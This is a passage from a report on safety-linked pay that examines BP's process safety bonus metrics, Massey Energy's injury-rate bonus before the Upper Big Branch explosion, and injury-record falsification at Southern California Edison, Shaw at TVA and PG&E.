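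In 2014 BP's safety results earned 14 points out of a possible 60, less than half of what meeting the targets would have earned. Dudley's bonus still came to 110% of target, or $3.0 million, because BP did so well on operating cash flow and cost cuts. His safety points were worth about $384,000. If BP had met all three safety targets, he would have received about $438,000 more. Of that, $274,000 was for Tier 1 events, the measure closest to the accidents BP most needed to prevent. The $438,000 was a real penalty, but it was small beside his total pay of $12.7 million before pension.

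Unusually, BP also tied some of the larger amounts to safety. Dudley had put two-thirds of his 2011 bonus into shares, and whether he received them depended on the pay committee's view of safety and environmental performance from 2012 to 2014. The committee consulted the board's safety committee, a step Transocean's bonus process did not require, and released the shares in full. With matching shares and dividends, they were worth $3.4 million. Safety also determined a ninth of a separate long-term award covering the same three years. That portion paid the maximum, which works out at about $1.2 million for Dudley.

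As a result, the 28 Tier 1 events of 2014 earned Dudley nothing under the annual bonus but the maximum score under the long-term award. The annual target required an improvement on recent results, while the long-term award compared 2014 with 2011, when BP had far more events. The long-term target was a 10–15% improvement, and Tier 1 events had fallen by 62%. A three-year comparison is less affected by luck than an annual one, but a bad first year makes the target easy to meet.

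### The 2016 shareholder vote

BP kept the same safety measures and the same 30% weight for 2015. At its annual meeting in April 2016, shareholders rejected the 2015 pay report, with 59% of votes cast against it. Dudley's total pay had risen by about 20% to nearly $20 million, although BP had lost $6.5 billion as the oil price collapsed. The vote was advisory, so the board did not have to reduce the payment. It defended the award by pointing to BP's strong safety and operating results.

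The design of the bonus made such a clash likely. Full marks for safety would earn 60% of the target bonus however much money BP lost. The financial measures did little to limit the bonus either. For 2014, BP had assessed them using the oil price it had assumed when setting the targets, so that executives would neither gain nor lose from a price they could not control. Even so, safety can't have been the main reason for a package of that size. In 2014, more than three-quarters of Dudley's pay before pension had come from shares.

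Shareholders' complaint about the total was understandable, but a safety bonus works as intended when it pays out in a loss-making year, because that is when the pressure to cut costs is greatest. The more sensible lesson is to limit the rest of the package. BP partly did this, and Dudley's pay for 2016 was about 40% lower.

### Fewer serious leaks, with several possible causes

BP has far fewer serious process safety events than it used to. It reported a 62% fall in Tier 1 events from 2011 to 2014, when there were 28, which implies about 74 in 2011. There were 3 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from about 74 to 5.

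BP also changed in other ways. In 2013 it sold the Texas City refinery and another large refinery in Carson, California, and a company with fewer plants should have fewer leaks. BP's bonus plans count events rather than using a rate per plant or per hour worked, so selling a leaky refinery improves the result, just as repairing it does. The new safety division, closer attention from regulators and the memory of 2010 may all have helped too. Because these changes overlapped with the new bonuses, BP's record alone can't show how much the bonuses contributed. Comparing BP with similar companies that paid their executives differently would be more informative.

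BP also reports the numbers itself. API's definitions leave less room for interpretation than a near-miss report does, but someone still has to estimate how much gas escaped, and an estimate just under the Tier 1 limit moves an event to Tier 2. Tier 2 events also fell in 2025, from 35 to 22, which is some reassurance that the steep fall in Tier 1 events didn't come from low estimates.

Even an honest count gives every Tier 1 event the same weight, so a blowout on the scale of Macondo would presumably add one to the total, as would a much smaller gas leak that hurt nobody. The decline is good evidence that BP has become better at containing oil and gas, but weaker evidence that another disaster has become less likely.

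### BP's current policy

For 2025, the safety and sustainability category had a 30% weight in the annual bonus, but half of that depended on carbon emissions. Process safety accounted for 26 of the 163 points in the final score. For 2026, the board removed emissions from the annual bonus and cut the category to 15%, all of it for process safety. Operations now count for 20% and financial results for 65%.

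BP also merged Tier 1 and Tier 2 events into a single count for 2026 because there were now too few Tier 1 events to set a meaningful target. The statistical reasoning is sound, because with so few events, chance alone can change the payout even when the underlying risk stays the same. Suppose a company's true average is six Tier 1 events a year, which was the 2025 target. If events occur at random and independently, the company would have four or fewer in about 29% of years, enough for the maximum payout, and nine or more in about 15% of years, enough to eliminate the payout.

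The merged count is steadier, but an additional serious release reduces managers' bonuses no more than a minor one does. Because most of the events are in Tier 2, managers can also meet the target by preventing lesser leaks. BP could have kept the distinction by giving Tier 1 events more points in the combined total, or by averaging Tier 1 events over several years.

The bonus formula does not count deaths. Under a separate framework used since 2024, BP's pay committee asks the safety committee what went wrong and how far the company could have foreseen the death. Four workers died in 2025, including a contractor repairing a site at Thorntons, a chain that BP owns. The safety committee judged the contractor's accident unforeseeable and not a sign of a wider problem, and the pay committee cut the bonus score by 4 points, from 163 to 159. A cut of that size would cost Meg O'Neill, who became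 chief executive in April 2026, £72,000 at her salary of £1.6 million.

The other three deaths occurred at TravelCenters of America, a truck-stop business with about 20,000 employees that BP bought in 2023. They did not affect the group bonus because BP had excluded the business from its group safety measures for three years, until the end of 2025, while it introduced its own systems. BP reduced bonuses under the local plan instead. A transition period may be justified because new owners inherit hazards they did not create, but three years is long, and the group plan covers the executives who decide whether to buy a business and how quickly to make it safe. The committee plans to review the framework during 2026.

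O'Neill's annual bonus can reach 225% of salary and her long-term share awards 500%, according to Bloomberg's *BP's Incoming CEO Meg O'Neill to Earn £1.6 Million Base Salary* (2026). In a full year, perfect process safety results would earn her £540,000, about 4% of the £13.2 million she could receive in salary, bonus and shares at their grant value. Safety no longer has a fixed weight in the long-term award, but the committee considers overall safety before it releases the shares.

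The largest potential penalty now comes from malus and clawback, the powers to cancel or reclaim pay. In 2014 BP could use them on every form of performance pay except the cash part of the annual bonus. The 2026 policy covers all incentive awards and lists "a material safety or environmental failure" as a reason to use either power, generally for three years after an award vests and sometimes longer. The committee decides what counts as material and how much to take. It did not use these powers in the last financial year before the report.

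## Mining: Massey Energy's injury-rate bonus and pay cuts after deaths at large miners

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the deadliest US coal mine disaster in 40 years. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had recently paid its chief executive, Don Blankenship, a bonus that depended partly on a record low injury rate. Federal investigators later found that the mine had left many injuries out of its reports.

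### What Blankenship's bonus rewarded

Blankenship's target bonus for 2009 was $900,000, and he could earn up to 2.5 times that amount. Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* lists ten measures, which the table condenses.

| Measure | Weight | Result needed for the maximum | 2009 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit before interest and tax | 15% | $345 million | $227 million |
| Coal produced and sold | 15% | 45 million tons | 36.7 million tons |
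| Productivity, underground and surface | 10% | 225 feet per shift; 5.00 tons per hour | 215; 4.64 |
| Contracts fulfilled | 15% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Cut in environmental violations | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Cut in the lost-time injury rate | 10% | 2% | 13.9% |
| Staff quitting | 15% | 14% or less | 12.8% |
| Succession planning and workforce diversity | 10% | Various | Mixed |

In Massey's bonus plan, profit, output and productivity together had four times the weight of the injury rate, and staff retention also had more weight than injuries. WVIA (2010) pointed out that the injury rate was the only safety measure. The plan rewarded fewer environmental violations but did not include violations of mine safety law.

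The mining industry's injury rate is called "non-fatal days lost" (NFDL), but it counts injuries that keep people off work, not the days they miss. It is calculated in the same way as the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). It excludes deaths, as well as injuries that need stitches but no time off. The Upper Big Branch explosion killed 29 people and injured two, so it could have added at most two cases to the rate.

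The target was very easy to meet. Blankenship would earn half the target amount for this measure if the rate merely stayed level, and the maximum if it fell by 2%. Massey's output and productivity figures imply that its employees worked about 15.4 million hours in 2009. The 2008 rate was 1.93, so the difference between no improvement and the maximum was

(2% × 1.93) × 15.4 million ÷ 200,000 = 3 injuries

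Those three injuries, across a company with dozens of mines, were worth $180,000 in bonus, or $60,000 each. The actual fall of 13.9% earned the maximum, which by the published scale was 10% × $900,000 × 2.5 = $225,000. Blankenship's whole bonus was $1,278,000. (Massey did not publish the payout for each measure. The scales produce a somewhat higher total than it paid, so at least one measure must have earned less than its scale implies.)

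The injury rate also had a 10% weight in two much larger awards, which could pay Blankenship up to 480,000 units that tracked the share price. If the weight applied to that maximum, the injury rate earned him 48,000 units, worth about $2.0 million at the year-end price of $42.01. Together with the bonus, that would be about 15% of the $15.1 million that Massey says he received under his pay agreement for 2009. Most executives in earlier sections had only a few percent of their pay tied to safety. Blankenship therefore had a strong financial reason to want a low reported injury rate.

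### Injuries missing from the record

Massey announced that 2009 was its safest year ever. According to Schmidt in *Massey gets safe*, its injury rate that year was 1.67, down from the previous record of 1.93 in 2008, when the average for US bituminous coal mines was 2.95. In a presentation headed "History of safety excellence", the company also told shareholders that its rate was 0.79 for the first quarter of 2010, which ended five days before the explosion. It used the figure to show constant improvement.

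The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) audited Upper Big Branch's accident records after the explosion. It compared the mine's reported injury rate with the corrected rate and with the national rate for underground bituminous mines.

| Year | National rate | Rate the mine reported | Rate after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 4.79 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 2007 | 4.74 | 2.41 | 2.89 |
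| 2008 | 4.26 | 6.07 | 11.50 |
| 2009 | 4.04 | 5.81 | 10.24 |
| 2010 | 3.58 | 4.16 | 5.82 |

In 2009 the corrected injury rate was 76% higher than the reported rate and 2.5 times the national rate. MSHA also states that the mine had twice as many accidents that year as it reported. Both figures can be correct because operators must report some accidents that injure nobody. Schmidt's *Some Massey accidents not reported* describes violations involving unreported roof falls and injuries, and two involving miners with black lung disease who wanted to transfer out of dusty areas.

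Even the injury rates that Upper Big Branch reported for 2008 and 2009 were more than 40% above the national average, so a director could have seen without the audit that the mine was unusually dangerous. But Blankenship's pay depended on the company-wide average, which hid one bad mine among many better ones, much as Transocean's fleet average hid the Deepwater Horizon.

NPR's *Feds Still Finding Problems At Old Massey Mines* (2011) reported that two other former Massey mines, Randolph and Justice No. 1, had also misreported or omitted 24 injuries in 2010. Miners missed 1,125 days of work because of those injuries, an average of 47 days each, so the injuries were clearly serious enough to report.

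### Two sets of books and the pressure to produce

Mine operators must list every hazard they find in an examination book that federal inspectors and miners can read. Managers at Upper Big Branch recorded some hazards only in internal production and maintenance books. Operators may keep a second book, as MSHA's coal administrator explained in Safety and Health Magazine's *MSHA*, but it is illegal to leave hazards out of the official one.

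Some of the missing entries described the conditions that led to the explosion. MSHA concluded that worn cutting bits on the longwall shearer, a machine that cuts coal along a wide face, had struck sandstone and ignited methane. Working water sprays could have prevented the ignition, but seven nozzles were missing. According to a maintenance entry from 1 March 2010, workers removed eight sprays from each end of the shearer and ran it that way for the rest of the shift. The next day's production report recorded that a crew had stopped work to clear methane from another part of the mine, but neither problem appeared in the official book.

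The burning methane then set off coal dust, and the dust explosion killed the miners. Mines prevent such explosions by spreading crushed limestone, called rock dust, which keeps coal dust from burning. Of the 1,353 dust samples that investigators took in the affected area, 90.5% failed the legal standard.

A pay committee that asked for the official records would have found them alarming. MSHA issued 460 ordinary safety citations at the mine in 2009, up from 189 in 2008. In the 2009 fiscal year it also issued more orders there for violations involving serious negligence than at any other US coal mine. Either count would have been a better safety measure for the bonus than the injury rate, partly because it came from federal inspectors. Both counts were probably too low, however, because security guards warned people at the mine when inspectors arrived. Miners testified that crews then spread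 rock dust and redirected air to the section the inspectors were about to visit.

Miners also described heavy pressure to keep producing. Foremen had to report their output regularly and explain any stoppage. One foreman testified that when a colleague, Edward Jones, stopped to fix the ventilation, the mine superintendent passed on a threat from the subsidiary's president to "get rid of every one of you". Jones later died in the explosion. An official suspended another foreman who had spent an hour or two repairing ventilation walls. One employee testified that Blankenship had pressed managers to restart production at once. Miners made no complaint to MSHA about underground hazards for almost four years before the explosion, and several said they feared losing their jobs.

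West Virginia's governor appointed a separate panel led by Davitt McAteer, a former head of federal mine safety. McAteer, Beall and colleagues (2011), in *Upper Big Branch*, called the explosion "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices". They concluded that Massey had put "the drive to produce coal above worker safety", as quoted in KUNC's *Report Blasts Massey For Deviance In Safety Culture* (2011). The panel also found that the explosion was preventable and that poor ventilation had let methane build up, according to PBS NewsHour's *Report on Mine Disaster Blames a Corporate Culture That Overlooked Safety* (2011).

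The trade magazine Coal Age objected in *The West Virginia Governor's Independent Report* that the panel's work was a narrative built from interviews and full of conjecture, and that it treated executives' refusal to testify as a sign of guilt. The last objection is fair in principle. But MSHA reached similar conclusions about the mine from dust samples, equipment tests and the company's own books, so the main findings don't depend on the panel's choice of witnesses.

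### Whether the bonus caused the underreporting

There is strong evidence that Massey mines left injuries out of their reports, but only circumstantial evidence that anyone did so to raise a bonus. MSHA gives no motive for the underreporting where it sets out the corrected injury rates. Even without a bonus, mine managers would have had reasons to leave injuries unreported, such as avoiding attention from inspectors or their own bosses.

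Massey Energy reported two companywide injury rates for 2009, and it is unclear why they differ. It first announced a rate of 1.67 and paid bonuses based on a 13.9% fall, but its amended annual report for 2010 gave the 2009 rate as 2.33. For the same hours worked, the higher rate implies about 50 more injuries. It would have been a 21% rise from the published 2008 rate of 1.93, and Blankenship would have received nothing for this part of his bonus.

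Massey may have added injuries that MSHA's auditors found, or it may have changed how it counted them. If it changed the method, the 2008 rate would have to be recalculated too, and 2009 might still have been an improvement. Massey used the new figure without comment when it explained its bonuses.

The timing doesn't show whether the bonus was the cause either. The gap between reported and corrected injury rates at Upper Big Branch widened sharply in 2008, the first year of a new two-year pay agreement for Blankenship, but the board had modelled that agreement on the one for 2007. Showing that the bonus caused the gap would require evidence such as an instruction from a manager who mentioned the target, or a comparison between mines whose managers earned money for low rates and mines whose managers did not.

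The plan's design was a mistake whatever the motive. It paid for small changes in a number that the company itself compiled. Massey's clawback policy applied only when the company restated its financial results and an executive's intentional misconduct had helped cause the restatement, so the board had no policy for recovering a bonus if the injury rate proved wrong.

### Bonuses for the year of the explosion

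For 2010 the board raised Blankenship's target bonus to $1.5 million. Profit, output, cost and productivity together determined 52.75% of the target, and the injury rate determined 10.5%. The injury rate rose to 2.74, so he received nothing for that part. He still received $669,251, partly because Massey had fulfilled its contracts and reduced its environmental violations. The pay committee had almost no discretion over his bonus, and no measure in the formula counted deaths.

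It did have discretion over a quarter of the other executives' target bonuses, and could pay up to twice that amount. It gave four of the five the maximum for 2010, when 29 miners died and the company lost $166.6 million. None of them had received the maximum for 2009, which Massey called its safest year. The chief operating officer, J. Christopher Adkins, missed all his numerical goals, including the injury rate, and received $227,500 entirely through discretion. Baxter Phillips, who succeeded Blankenship as chief executive in December, received $490,490, $95,000 more than for 2009.

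Massey's committee said that factors outside the executives' control had hurt their results and that it wanted to retain the executives. Massey blamed its poor year partly on stricter enforcement after the explosion, so the committee was in effect compensating managers for the consequences of a disaster at their own company. Transocean's committee, by contrast, used its discretion to reduce bonuses after deaths.

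Schmidt reported in *Blankenship to net $US12M retirement* that Blankenship left with $12 million in cash. In 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour, and a judge imposed the harshest penalty, a year in prison.

### BHP after Samarco and Vale after Brumadinho

Two much larger mining companies cut or withheld executive pay after dams holding mine waste collapsed in Brazil. The first collapse, in November 2015, killed 19 people. The dam belonged to Samarco, an iron ore company that BHP and Vale owned equally.

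BHP's chief executive, Andrew Mackenzie, received no annual bonus for the year to June 2016. Losing the bonus, which had been about $2.3 million the year before, cut his total pay by about half, from $4.6 million to $2.2 million. Transocean's committee took only 1.7% from Steven Newman. But BHP also lost $6.4 billion that year as commodity prices fell, so Mackenzie's bonus would probably have shrunk even without the dam failure.

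On 25 January 2019 a dam at Vale's mine near Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. Two days later Vale's board suspended executives' bonuses and other variable pay, along with dividends. The chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, stepped aside in March.

Suspending pay lets a board wait to decide how much to take until investigators establish why a dam failed, which can take months or years. If the board has already paid the money, it may struggle to get it back. But a suspension costs executives nothing unless the board later cancels the pay, and it may be less willing to do so once public anger has faded.

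### Whether pay cuts after deaths punish bad luck

Some boards prefer to set a fixed deduction for each death in advance rather than decide after the event. Suppose a mining company takes 10% off the target bonus for every death, and its chief executive has the package from the first section, with total pay of $10 million, of which $1.5 million is the bonus. Each death reduces the executive's pay by $150,000, or 1.5% of the total. Ten deaths eliminate the bonus, so the executive loses the same amount whether a disaster kills ten people or 29.

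Critics object that such deductions depend heavily on chance. If the company averages two deaths a year, and deaths occur independently, an executive who halves the risk can expect one death a year and an extra $150,000 in bonus. But there is about an 18% chance that more people will die in the year after the improvement than in the year before it. The board would then cut the bonus of someone who had made the mines much safer. Disasters make this problem worse, because one event can kill dozens of people after decades without a serious accident. The opposite error, rewarding executives for safety when their mines are dangerous, is at least as harmful. Massey's executives earned the maximum for safety in 2009, when Upper Big Branch was already very dangerous.

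The usual reply is that leaders are responsible for outcomes, which is partly persuasive because executives keep the gains from good luck. A coal company's profits and share price depend on the price of coal, which no chief executive controls. Boards also often protect executives from bad luck. When Massey calculated a long-term cash award for 2007 to 2009, it left out a $250 million court judgment against the company, which it considered extraordinary. If the committee added back the full amount, the adjustment raised Blankenship's award by about $248,000, to $552,815. That is more than his bonus for the injury rate. A board that protects executives' pay from a lost lawsuit has a weak case for saying that it can't fairly hold them responsible for deaths.

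Deaths are also a practical measure because companies can hardly hide them. Massey's mines failed to record injuries that kept people off work for weeks, but they could not have hidden the deaths of 29 miners. A deduction for deaths therefore limits what executives can gain from a falsely low injury rate.

The best way to deal with luck is to make the larger part of the penalty depend on what managers knew. BP's pay committee now considers whether the company could have foreseen a death, but it relies on the company's own safety committee to decide this. A stricter test, suggested by the Upper Big Branch explosion, is whether anyone had written down the hazard before the accident and whether managers had fixed it. In the month before the explosion, examiners noted on 99% of production shifts that one conveyor belt needed rock dust, and the explosion travelled along that belt.

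## Injury and safety records falsified or suppressed under bonus schemes

Massey's mines left injuries out of their reports, but there is only circumstantial evidence that anyone did so for a bonus. The link between money and false records is much clearer in two cases from the electricity industry. At Southern California Edison, workers and supervisors kept injuries out of the records partly to protect their bonuses. At the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants, a contractor's safety manager hid injuries while his company collected safety payments. A chief executive's pay was not central to either case.

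### Southern California Edison's safety rewards

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the prices that Edison may charge. From 1997, it also rewarded or penalized the company based on its performance, including its safety record. According to CPUC's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008), the benchmark was 13.0 injuries per 200,000 hours worked, based on Edison's records for 1987 to 1993. Unlike the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), this count included first aid cases. Edison earned a reward, paid by its customers, if its rate was more than 0.3 below the benchmark, and owed a penalty if it was more than 0.3 above. Edison collected $20 million for 1997 to 2000, or $5 million a year, and requested another $15 million for later years.

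Edison's employees had a separate bonus called Results Sharing. The maximum for a unionised worker rose from $400 in 1995 to about $3,600 in 1999. In the division that ran the power lines, safety and customer satisfaction together made up 30% of the goals in 1999, so at most about $1,080 per worker depended on them.

Edison reported these numbers to the commission:

| Year | First aid cases | Recordable injuries | Both together |
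|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 511 | 702 | 1,213 |
| 1998 | 320 | 684 | 1,004 |
| 1999 | 227 | 586 | 813 |
| 2000 | 174 | 457 | 631 |
| 2001 | 96 | 413 | 509 |
| 2002 | 72 | 299 | 371 |

Edison reported fewer first aid cases than recordable injuries every year, although minor injuries should far outnumber serious ones. The CPUC concluded that the company should have noticed this discrepancy, but the commission itself had the same figures and still paid the rewards.

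Edison's investigators later found that employees had kept injuries out of the records. Injured workers treated themselves or saw their own doctor instead of the company's. Timecards showed days lost to injury as sick leave or holiday. Some supervisors discouraged injury reports and recommended or tolerated these methods. A supervisor whose group had many recordable injuries risked discipline, a poor appraisal and lower pay.

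The regulator's reward to Edison counted both recordable and first-aid injuries, while the staff bonus counted only recordable ones. Relabelling a recordable injury as first aid therefore helped the staff bonus but not Edison's reward. To improve both results, someone had to keep the injury off the record altogether.

As early as 1999, Edison's auditors found more than 100 recordable injuries missing from the 1998 log. The company had reported an 8% fall in recordable injuries for that year, but they had risen by at least 4%. Edison kept claiming rewards after the audit. It eventually identified several hundred more missing cases from 1999 to mid-2004, on top of the 3,466 it had reported.

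The first aid figures were worse. One plant, Mohave, had 185 unreported first aid cases in 2002, when the whole company reported 72. Edison blamed poor record-keeping. According to EHS Today's *California Utility Admits Lying about Safety Data to Win Bonuses*, its general counsel, Stephen Pickett, said that "we simply never set up a comprehensive system" for first aid cases. Edison also pointed out that the benchmark years had the same gap, so the benchmark was too low as well. That is a fair point, but a gap that had always existed can't explain why reported first aid cases fell by 86% in five years.

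It is harder to say what Edison would have earned with honest records. If its roughly 12,000 employees worked full time, the 371 cases recorded in 2002 give a rate of about 3.1 per 100 employees, against a benchmark the commission had by then lowered to 9.8. Adding Mohave's 185 cases raises the rate only to about 4.6. Edison would have needed roughly 800 missing cases to reach the benchmark. That is possible, since Mohave alone had 185, but nobody can count unrecorded injuries. The commission's staff wanted it to assume the worst and impose the maximum safety penalty for all seven years, but the commission refused because it considered this too speculative.

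### How much the bonuses mattered at Edison

Edison's investigators concluded that safety bonuses and Results Sharing had "significantly contributed" to underreporting of less severe injuries such as sprains. Some employees said the bonuses were too small to matter, but many more named the bonuses, or prizes such as free meals and cinema tickets, as a factor. The commission went further and found that the safety goals in Results Sharing motivated employees to underreport recordable injuries.

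Workers also had reasons besides money for not reporting injuries. Some considered aches and strains a normal part of the job, and others feared discipline for the unsafe act that led to the injury. The union at the San Onofre nuclear plant described a more deliberate campaign that began soon after the regulator's scheme. Its witnesses testified that senior managers intimidated injured workers in interviews, and that the plant systematically disciplined people who reported injuries and reassigned managers who objected. Edison did not deny this but maintained that it had not significantly changed the statistics. According to the Los Angeles Times, Edison admitted only "limited instances" of managers trying to influence medical treatment.

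The safety fraud came to light after an investigation into Edison's customer surveys. In March 2003 an anonymous letter accused Edison's planners of giving a survey company false telephone numbers for customers so that dissatisfied ones would not be surveyed. Edison's auditors decided that any errors were inadvertent. A second letter that November accused managers of encouraging the practice, and Edison hired outside lawyers. The company examined its injury records only after the lawyers had confirmed misconduct.

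In September 2008 the commission ordered Edison to give up the following amounts:

| Part of the order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Safety rewards to refund | $20 million |
| Safety rewards to forgo | $15 million |
| Customer satisfaction rewards to refund | $28 million |
| Customer satisfaction rewards to forgo | $20 million |
| Staff bonus costs to refund to customers | $32.7 million |
| Fine | $30 million |
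| Total | $145.7 million |

The CPUC (2008) announced a penalty of about $146 million, but $83 million of that was reward money Edison could not show it had earned. Only the fine and the refund of staff bonuses, most of which Edison had already paid out, left the company worse off than it would have been without the reward scheme. Edison had proposed a fine of $2.5 million, and the commission's staff had asked for up to $102.2 million. The CPUC thought the violations were severe enough to justify a fine near the top of the legal range, but it settled on just under $12,000 a day because of mitigating factors.

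### The Shaw Group at the Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a power company owned by the US government. It hired the Shaw Group, a construction and engineering firm, to maintain and modify three nuclear plants and help restart a reactor at one of them. Shaw could earn safety bonuses based on its injury rates. Its safety manager, Walter Cardin, produced the rates.

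Cardin understated the number and severity of injuries from 2004 to 2006. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Tennessee reports in *Former Shaw Group Safety Manager At TVA Nuclear Sites Sentenced* that prosecutors presented evidence of more than 80 injuries he had not properly recorded, including broken bones, torn ligaments and hernias. Shaw used the false injury rates to collect over $2.5 million. Some employees testified that they had received medical treatment late or not at all because of the fraud.

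A jury convicted Cardin of major fraud against TVA in November 2012, and in April 2013 a judge sentenced him to 78 months in prison. The sentence was longer because he had lied at the trial, where he denied knowing that bonuses depended on how he classified injuries. Investigators had found emails about it in his desk drawers.

Leaving a few injuries out of the records can noticeably change the injury rate, even at a large site. The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Man sentenced in TVA fraud case* reported that between 1,500 and 2,000 of the contractor's employees worked at one location. At that size, hiding ten injuries in a year lowers TRIR by 0.5 to 0.67.

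Under a civil agreement in 2008, Shaw repaid twice the bonuses it had wrongly received. A company that keeps such bonuses if undetected and repays double if caught still profits on average when the chance of discovery is below 50%, though legal costs and lost contracts lower that threshold somewhat. Discovery is also slow and expensive. TVA's inspector general spent six years on the case and reviewed more than 500,000 documents. Cardin's prison term was a much stronger deterrent, but he was an employee, and the bonuses had gone to his employer. The US Attorney's Office does not report that he received any of the money.

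### Pacific Gas and Electric's late tickets

People can also falsify measures unrelated to injuries. In California, anyone planning to dig must notify a call centre, which alerts the owners of buried pipes and cables. The owners then have two working days to mark the location of their lines, unless the excavator agrees to wait longer. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) logged each request as a "ticket" and tracked how many it answered late.

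Employees who were running late often recorded that the excavator had agreed to a new start time, when they had only left a message or made no contact. A software fault also stopped the clock whenever someone opened the record. In October 2012 a PG&E manager wrote that officially 99.2% of tickets were completed on time, while supervisors told him it was "more like 60%".

PG&E's records showed 34,998 late tickets from 2012 to February 2017. Consultants estimated that the true number could be as high as 170,135, according to CPUC's *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Allen* (2020), though their method was more likely to overcount than to undercount. PG&E conceded that its employees had falsified some tickets deliberately, but nobody established how many. Late responses contributed to 67 incidents in which excavators hit PG&E gas lines. PG&E had negotiated a penalty of $65 million, which the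 judge raised to $110 million. Staff at Energy Safety (2021), a California office that oversees utilities, thought it would be naive to assume that only PG&E had such problems.

Some evidence links the false records to pay. Consultants PG&E hired found that late tickets had counted towards supervisors' annual bonuses until December 2012. That month a manager told supervisors by email that late tickets would no longer affect their bonuses, and added, "We want to see real late tickets from now on". CPUC safety staff inferred that supervisors had previously had a "perverse" incentive to let employees enter false notes. Two senior executives later testified that the only measure of this work in PG&E's bonus plans was the number of times someone damaged its lines per thousand tickets. Both accounts can be true if the executives were describing the plans after 2012.

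The falsification continued after PG&E removed the bonus. A new director of the department demanded zero late tickets, and supervisors said he led by intimidation. The department reported only 44 late tickets in 2016. Performance reviews added to the pressure. A vice-president's 2015 review credited him with cutting late tickets by 99% in the second half of the year, "effectively eliminating this issue". PG&E's experience suggests that a target backed by threats and appraisals can lead staff to falsify records even without a bonus, so removing a bad measure from the bonus solves only part of the problem.

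### How an injury disappears from the record

Under a group prize, a worker who reports an injury can cost everyone else money. Suppose a company promises 50 workers $100 each if nobody reports an injury that year. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $100 and costs colleagues a total of $4,900. The worker may worry more about facing 49 annoyed colleagues than about losing the $100. Edison's investigators found that this pressure could grow when a bonus increased with the length of an injury-free streak. After someone reports an injury, an all-or-nothing prize gives the group no further reason to be careful until the next period starts.

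Supervisors can also keep injuries out of the rate by influencing medical treatment, which often determines whether an injury counts. Under California's rules, which closely resemble the federal ones, elastic wraps, massage and ordinary doses of painkillers are first aid, which doesn't make an injury recordable. An injury does become recordable if it is treated with a brace with rigid stays or physical therapy, or if a doctor recommends a painkiller at prescription strength. A supervisor who goes along to the clinic can therefore lower the injury rate by persuading the doctor to choose the milder treatment. That treatment is sometimes adequate, but when it isn't, the worker's recovery suffers.

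Someone in the office can also reclassify an injury afterwards, without changing the treatment. When Edison reviewed about 100 injuries that San Onofre had reported internally in 1999, it found that 30 were misclassified, including 13 that should have been recordable. Such errors can be honest because the rules are complicated, but at Shaw, Cardin deliberately misrepresented how injuries had happened and how serious they were.

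Even without a bonus scheme, a worker who expects a warning, a drug test or a reputation as a troublemaker has enough reason not to report an injury, and minor injuries are easy to hide. Fear and bonuses also reinforce each other. A supervisor who may lose a bonus has a motive to frighten workers, and frightened workers are less likely to object when someone reclassifies their injuries.

### What surveys and studies find

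For *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, surveyed a random sample of 1,187 from 4,048 doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialised in occupational health. More than a third of practitioners had felt pressure from employers or workers to provide too little treatment so that an injury need not be recorded (the margin of error was at most 7 percentage points). The survey shows that such pressure is common, but not how often practitioners gave in or how often a bonus was behind the request. Employers also leave injuries unrecorded to hold down insurance costs and win contracts.

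Inspectors are unlikely to find the missing cases. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) audited the injury records of about 250 worksites a year, out of some 130,000 in the high-hazard industries it surveyed. The audits took place roughly two years after the injuries, and inspectors did not always interview workers, the only people likely to know about an unrecorded injury.

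GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimated from a survey of manufacturers that 22% rewarded workers for low injury rates in 2010 and 14% rewarded behaviour such as suggesting improvements. Among manufacturers with 250 or more workers, 45% rewarded low rates. Policies that could frighten workers out of reporting injuries were more common, with 69% of manufacturers disciplining people for unsafe behaviour and 56% testing for drugs and alcohol after an incident.

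GAO also reviewed the academic research and found only two studies that had tested whether incentive programmes affected injury reporting. Neither found an effect. One, a survey of nurses, looked at rewards for low injury rates, and the other looked at rewards for behaviour. Both relied on what workers thought or remembered about reporting, and neither compared injuries in medical records with injuries in company logs, so they are weak evidence that bonuses are harmless. Several experts told GAO that researchers seldom have access to medical records. Edison's investigators had better evidence because they could compare internal records with official ones and interview the people involved, but they studied only one company.

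Peters and Kosmoski, researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, cite studies suggesting that government databases miss about 60% of work injuries. Not all of these missing injuries were suppressed. GAO notes that 83% of employers are generally exempt from keeping injury records because they are small or their industry has historically had low injury rates.

Peters and Kosmoski report on safety surveys of 1,356 miners at five underground coal mines between 2009 and 2012. Only 45.7% agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation against people who raised concerns, and about half believed they could openly challenge management's decisions. Four of the five mines offered everyone money or prizes if nobody reported an injury in a set period, such as a month. One miner said that people on a shift credited with more than 500 days without an injury had broken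 a leg and a foot during that time. They saw a doctor, came back the next day and, if they could not work, sat in the office.

Another mine offered two equal bonuses for moving its longwall coal-cutting equipment. Miners earned one by finishing within a set number of days and the other by finishing without an injury that kept anyone off work. Together, the bonuses gave miners a reason to hurry and to hide any resulting injuries. One miner said that anyone who reported an injury during the move would be "ostracized".

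The interviews explain well why miners don't report injuries, but they can't show how much the safety bonuses contributed to underreporting. The researchers chose only five mines and did not count unreported injuries. All five mines also paid for output, which gave miners another reason not to stop and fill in a report.

### Workers' bonuses and executives' bonuses

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people well below executive level. Edison's staff bonus covered workers and their managers, Shaw's payments went to a company, and PG&E's late-ticket measure affected supervisors. The manufacturers in GAO's survey rewarded individual frontline workers twice as often as supervisors. None of these sources tests whether a safety bonus for a chief executive reduces injury reporting.

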